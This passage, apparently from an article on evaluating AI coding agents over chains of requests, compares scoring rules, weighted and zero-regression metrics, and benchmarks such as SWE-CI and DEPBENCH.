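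The agent had written those decorators in an earlier conversation that it no longer had access to. In earlier runs with one continuous conversation per chain, Fable 5 passed all twenty requests in 65.7% of chains. With a new conversation for each request, its first attempts had a clean record in 36.4% of chains. Three other models scored 11 to 16 points higher with a continuous conversation. The comparison was not controlled, so memory may explain only part of the gap.

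Faulty tests also matter more in a chain. If 1% of requests have a test that rejects correct work, about 18% of twenty-request chains will contain at least one such test, and even a perfect agent couldn't complete those chains. A second model reran 1,733 doubtful failures and attributed 795 of them to tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. That is about 17% of all 4,787 failures, so the agents' true completion rates are probably higher than reported.

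### Whether to stop at the first failure

Suppose an agent misses a requirement at request 4 of a ten-request chain, happens to fix it at request 6, and makes no other mistakes. Its score depends heavily on the rule:

| Scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Stop at the first failure and give later requests zero | 3 of 10 |
| Continue, and grade each request on its own tests | 9 of 10 |
| Continue, and also require earlier requests' tests to pass | 8 of 10 |
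| Grade only the final code | pass |
| Require a clean record | fail |

In *EvoCode-Bench*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds each and stop a task at the first failure. They argue that continuing would mix two skills, keeping sound code working and recovering from broken code. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 78.9%, when every round started from a correct reference solution. When it had to build on its own code, it came third with 44.0%, even though this score counts the best of four attempts for each round.

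Stopping a chain at the first mistake saves money, but it makes the score depend heavily on where that mistake occurs. In a twenty-request chain, an agent whose only mistake is at request 2 scores 5%, while one whose only mistake is at request 20 scores 95%. The evaluator also can't tell whether the agent would have repaired the damage. In BOBA, the share of chains that ended with sound code was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than the share with no mistakes at any step.

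If the agent never learns its results, continuing after a failure is better when the budget allows. The run is the same up to the first failure either way, so the evaluator can calculate every score in the table from one complete run.

### Giving later steps more weight

Another option is to score the code after every step and give later steps more weight. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 100 tasks from 68 Python projects. Each task covers an average of 233 days of real development. An "architect" agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent implements them. The agents repeat this for up to 20 rounds, so they can discover tests they broke in earlier rounds.

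Let n be the number of tests that the code passes now, n₀ the number at the start and n* the number that the developers' final version passes. The score for a round is

a = (n − n₀) / (n* − n₀) if n is at least n₀, and (n − n₀) / n₀ otherwise.

It is 1 when the agents have closed the whole gap and −1 when they have broken every test that passed at the start. For N rounds, the overall score is

EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺa_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ),

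where γ is at least 1. If one agent scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 over three rounds and another scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, both average 0.5 when γ = 1. With γ = 2, the first gets 0.46 and the second 0.63. The idea is that well-structured code should remain easy to extend, although a rising score could also come from an agent that merely starts slowly.

Gains and losses can cancel in EvoScore because it counts only the total number of passing tests. If the code starts with 100 passing tests and the target is 150, fixing 20 tests and breaking 10 gives the same result, 0.2, as fixing 10 and breaking none.

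Chen and colleagues therefore also report a zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which the agents never break a passing test. Most of the 20 models they tested scored below 25%, and only two, both Claude Opus models, exceeded 50%. The instructions forbade both agents to run tests, which probably made regressions more common. In BOBA, where agents could run tests and most of the models were newer, 57% to 77% of attempts had no regression.

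An agent that changes nothing has a perfect zero-regression rate, so this rate should be read alongside a measure of progress. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) scores new features and preserved behaviour separately for this reason. *SWE-EVO* (2025) combines them in its "Fix Rate", which gives partial credit for progress but is zero if any test that should keep passing fails.

### Breakage from upgraded dependencies

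Existing code can also break when developers upgrade an outside library that it uses. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Update from Hell*, collected 203 such cases in a benchmark called DEPBENCH. The agent has to install the new version and repair the project's code. To confirm that the upgrade really causes the problem, the researchers check four things:

- The original project passes its tests.
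- With the upgrade and the new tests but no repair, it fails.
- With the developers' repair added, it passes.
- With the repair and the new tests but no upgrade, it fails.

The best of ten combinations of model and scaffold, GPT-5.5 in Copilot CLI, solved 100 tasks (49.3%). There were 65 tasks that none of the ten solved. Language models labelled the failed runs, most often as incomplete migrations (36.5%). In one task, a library had changed its identifiers from one integer type to another. Two agents updated part of the project but left in place a helper function that converted the identifiers back to the old type.

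An upgrade can also make an old test wrong. After one database library changed its arithmetic, adding 1 to the largest allowed number had to produce an error, so the developers changed the test to check for that error. A chained evaluation that kept the old test would mark a correct upgrade as a failure.

DEPBENCH tasks are separate and start from working projects, so they don't measure how a half-finished upgrade affects later work. An evaluator could measure this effect by making the upgrade one step in a chain of changes to the same code.

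### Comparing two versions on chains

The chain completion rate is also an average, so it can hide regressions between versions. On first attempts in BOBA, Claude Opus 5 completed 170 chains and Opus 5.5 completed 187. Opus 5.5 completed 38 chains that Opus 5 had not, but failed to complete 21 (12%) of the chains that Opus 5 had. Because each model had only one attempt per chain, some of these differences are surely due to chance. Even the net improvement (p = 0.036) is not significant after correcting for all 45 comparisons among the ten models.

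Cuadron and Gupta resample whole projects in their bootstrap because chains from the same project share code. A company with only one project can't do this, but it can run several chains from its own history and read the first failure in each. They estimate that a chain costs about $17 on average with Fable 5 in a continuous conversation. At that price, running ten chains twice with each of two versions would cost about $680.
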